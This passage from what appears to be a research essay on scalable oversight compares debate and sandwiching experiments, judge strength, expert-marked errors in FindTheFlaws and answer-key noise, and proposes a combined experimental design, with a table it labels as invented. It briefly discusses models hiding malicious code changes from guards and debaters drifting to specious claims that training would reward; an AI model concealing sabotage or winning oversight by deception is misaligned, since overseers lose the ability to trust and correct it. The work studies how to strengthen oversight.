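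The slopes differed between games. When models hid malicious changes in code, general ability helped the opponents more than the guards. In debates about TruthfulQA questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On BoolQ, neither the judge's ability nor the debater's mattered much. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% with code, allowing for intermediate models to help close the gap in steps. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half of all debates.

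This approach is better for planning experiments than for predicting real failures. A judge on the lower or upper flat stretch of the curve can't show whether debate works, and Gemma 7B was probably on the lower one in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study. Plotting several judges' performance against their general ratings shows which of them are in between. The ratings are rough because Chatbot Arena records what people like, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains why some models did not fit their curve.

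### Marked errors in long answers

Most oversight experiments check only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge can reject a faulty program because a critic objected to a correct line, when the fault was elsewhere. The verdict still counts as a success, and a developer who trained on it would reward the critic for a false objection.

To detect this, an experimenter has to know where the fault is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialist subjects, with a record of what is wrong in most of the flawed ones. One collection, GPQA Diamond Plus, pairs GPQA questions with a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one written by an expert. Others contain models' own mistakes, described by experts. A judge has to decide whether the solution is sound and, if not,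 identify the error. Another model, from the Claude family, checks whether the judge and the expert have described the same error.

On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. A study that scored only verdicts would have rated the three models as about equally good judges.

The hardest material is arguments about Python programs that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in these only 40.1% of the time. Models did much better when the conclusion was also wrong, presumably because they could infer from it that the argument contained an error. The judges were weakest at catching bad reasoning before it leads to a bad result, which is what an overseer would want to do.

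If debate gets worse on harder questions, marked errors can also help explain why. The debaters may be pointing to genuine flaws that the judge no longer understands. Or telling the truth may no longer help a debater win, so both sides turn to specious claims. Accuracy falls either way, but the second case is more worrying because training would then reward dishonesty. An experimenter can compare the debaters' claims with the marked errors to see which kind they made.

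Several of the collections include a weak, a middling and a strong model, so a sandwiching experiment could be run entirely with models. Llama 3.3 70B, often the weakest, could be the judge, a model of intermediate strength could be the one supervised, and the strongest model or the experts' labels could supply the ground truth. No single line-up works for every collection, however. OpenAI's o3 led on most of the science and programming material, while o3-mini did very badly at finding errors in answers about law, where the Claude models were strong.

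### What wears the gap down

The most obvious threat to the gap is that models learn to answer the questions. GPQA, which Epoch AI considers unusually durable, lasted about two years, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. *RIP classic benchmarks*, also from Epoch AI, recommends dropping one of the features that the old tests shared: they used only text, were easy to grade, took little time, and covered things that human experts did better than models.

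Some of those changes would suit oversight research better than others. Images and long tasks could restore a gap without much affecting how the experimenter scores the judge. Questions that are hard to grade wouldn't work, because the experimenter has to know whether the judge was right. And if experts are no longer better than the models, they can't fill the expert role in a sandwiching experiment, so a program would have to check the answers, as it can with most code.

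A gap made by hiding the text lasts much better than a real capability gap, and new stories cost less to produce than new graduate-level science questions. An experimenter who uses a real capability gap can keep an old model as the judge, and its disadvantage against the newest debaters will grow every year. This works best with open models, which no company can withdraw. But the results would increasingly be about a judge that nobody would choose to rely on.

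Expert labels also contain mistakes and disagreements, which are a less visible problem. Experts in the right field answered at least a quarter of the GPQA questions incorrectly. In *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician described the same error as the reference answer only 34.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the best model. The reference answers drew on several clinicians, so a panel might have done better. Human agreement on the Python arguments was 59.6%, and 26.4% on those that were right for the wrong reasons. When experts differ this much, a judge who finds a real error that nobody listed gets no credit.

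Errors in the answer key matter more as the debaters improve. If 3% of the key is wrong, a test in which the model misses 60% of the questions is hardly affected. But when the model misses only 5%, more than half of its apparent mistakes could be errors in the key, and a judge who correctly sides with the model on those questions is marked wrong. QuALITY has some disputed answers too, but settling them takes only a few careful readers.

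All of these designs also require questions whose answers somebody can check. Debate is ultimately meant to help supervisors with questions that no expert can answer, and an experimenter could not score those supervisors. The nearest substitute is to hold the judge fixed, make the debaters stronger step by step, and see whether debate still helps as the gap widens. This gives evidence about larger gaps, but extending the result to questions nobody can check is still a guess. Hidden-text tests have the same limit, and they also never give the judge a text that is too hard for it to understand.

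A small model is also a questionable stand-in for a person. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the gap was largest for the human judges and the small open models, but of these two groups, debate helped only the humans. A person who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft can still notice when a debater dodges a question, while a small model may have been trained on more text about aircraft but be worse at detecting the evasion. Tests with weak models are cheap, easy to repeat, and directly relevant to training in which a model is the judge, but they can wrongly predict even the direction of the effect for human supervisors.

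### Varying the text and the judge separately

Both kinds of test have faults, so an experimenter would learn more by combining them than by choosing one. The basic design uses a strong judge and a weak judge, and shows each the document on some questions but hides it on others. The experimenter then measures each judge's accuracy with and without a debate. Keeping the same questions and debaters throughout removes most of the differences that make the existing studies hard to compare.

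Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Engels and colleagues compared many judges on QuALITY, but withheld the story from all of them. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave the article to four judges of different strength, but only when there was no debate. Neither experiment gave a weak judge both the document and the debate, which is the position of a supervisor who can open the file but not fully understand it.

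The following figures are invented to show how the results might be read.

| Judge | Document | Alone | With debate | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Hidden | 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% |
| Strong | Visible | 90% | 91% | 1 | 10% |
| Weak | Hidden | 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% |
| Weak | Visible | 65% | 70% | 5 | 14% |

A conventional hidden-text test reports only the top row, which would suggest that debate adds 25 points. The supervisor in the bottom row would gain 5. The two rows for the weak judge look different in points but similar as a share of errors removed, because a judge who starts at 65% has fewer mistakes left to correct. An experimenter should therefore choose between these scales before seeing the results. It would also help to show the strong judge just enough of the document to start at 65%, so that both judges have equal room to improve.

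The choice of document matters as much as the layout. QuALITY questions are too easy for a weak judge who can read the story, and the expert explanations that come with GPQA give the answer away. The Python material in *FindTheFlaws* looks more promising. Each item has a problem, a program and arguments about whether the program is right, so an experimenter could show the program to some judges and hide it from others. The judges could be programmers and people who have never written code, so the gap in ability would be a real one between people. Where experts have marked the errors in an argument, the experimenter could also check whether a judge rejected it for the right reason.

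Such an experiment needs more data than the usual comparison because it tests whether one gain is larger than another. With accuracies around 70%, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two gains takes roughly 650 verdicts in each of the four conditions, or about 2,600 in all. That many verdicts cost little to collect from model judges. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts from people, more than twice as many, for their study, which hid the stories from the judges.
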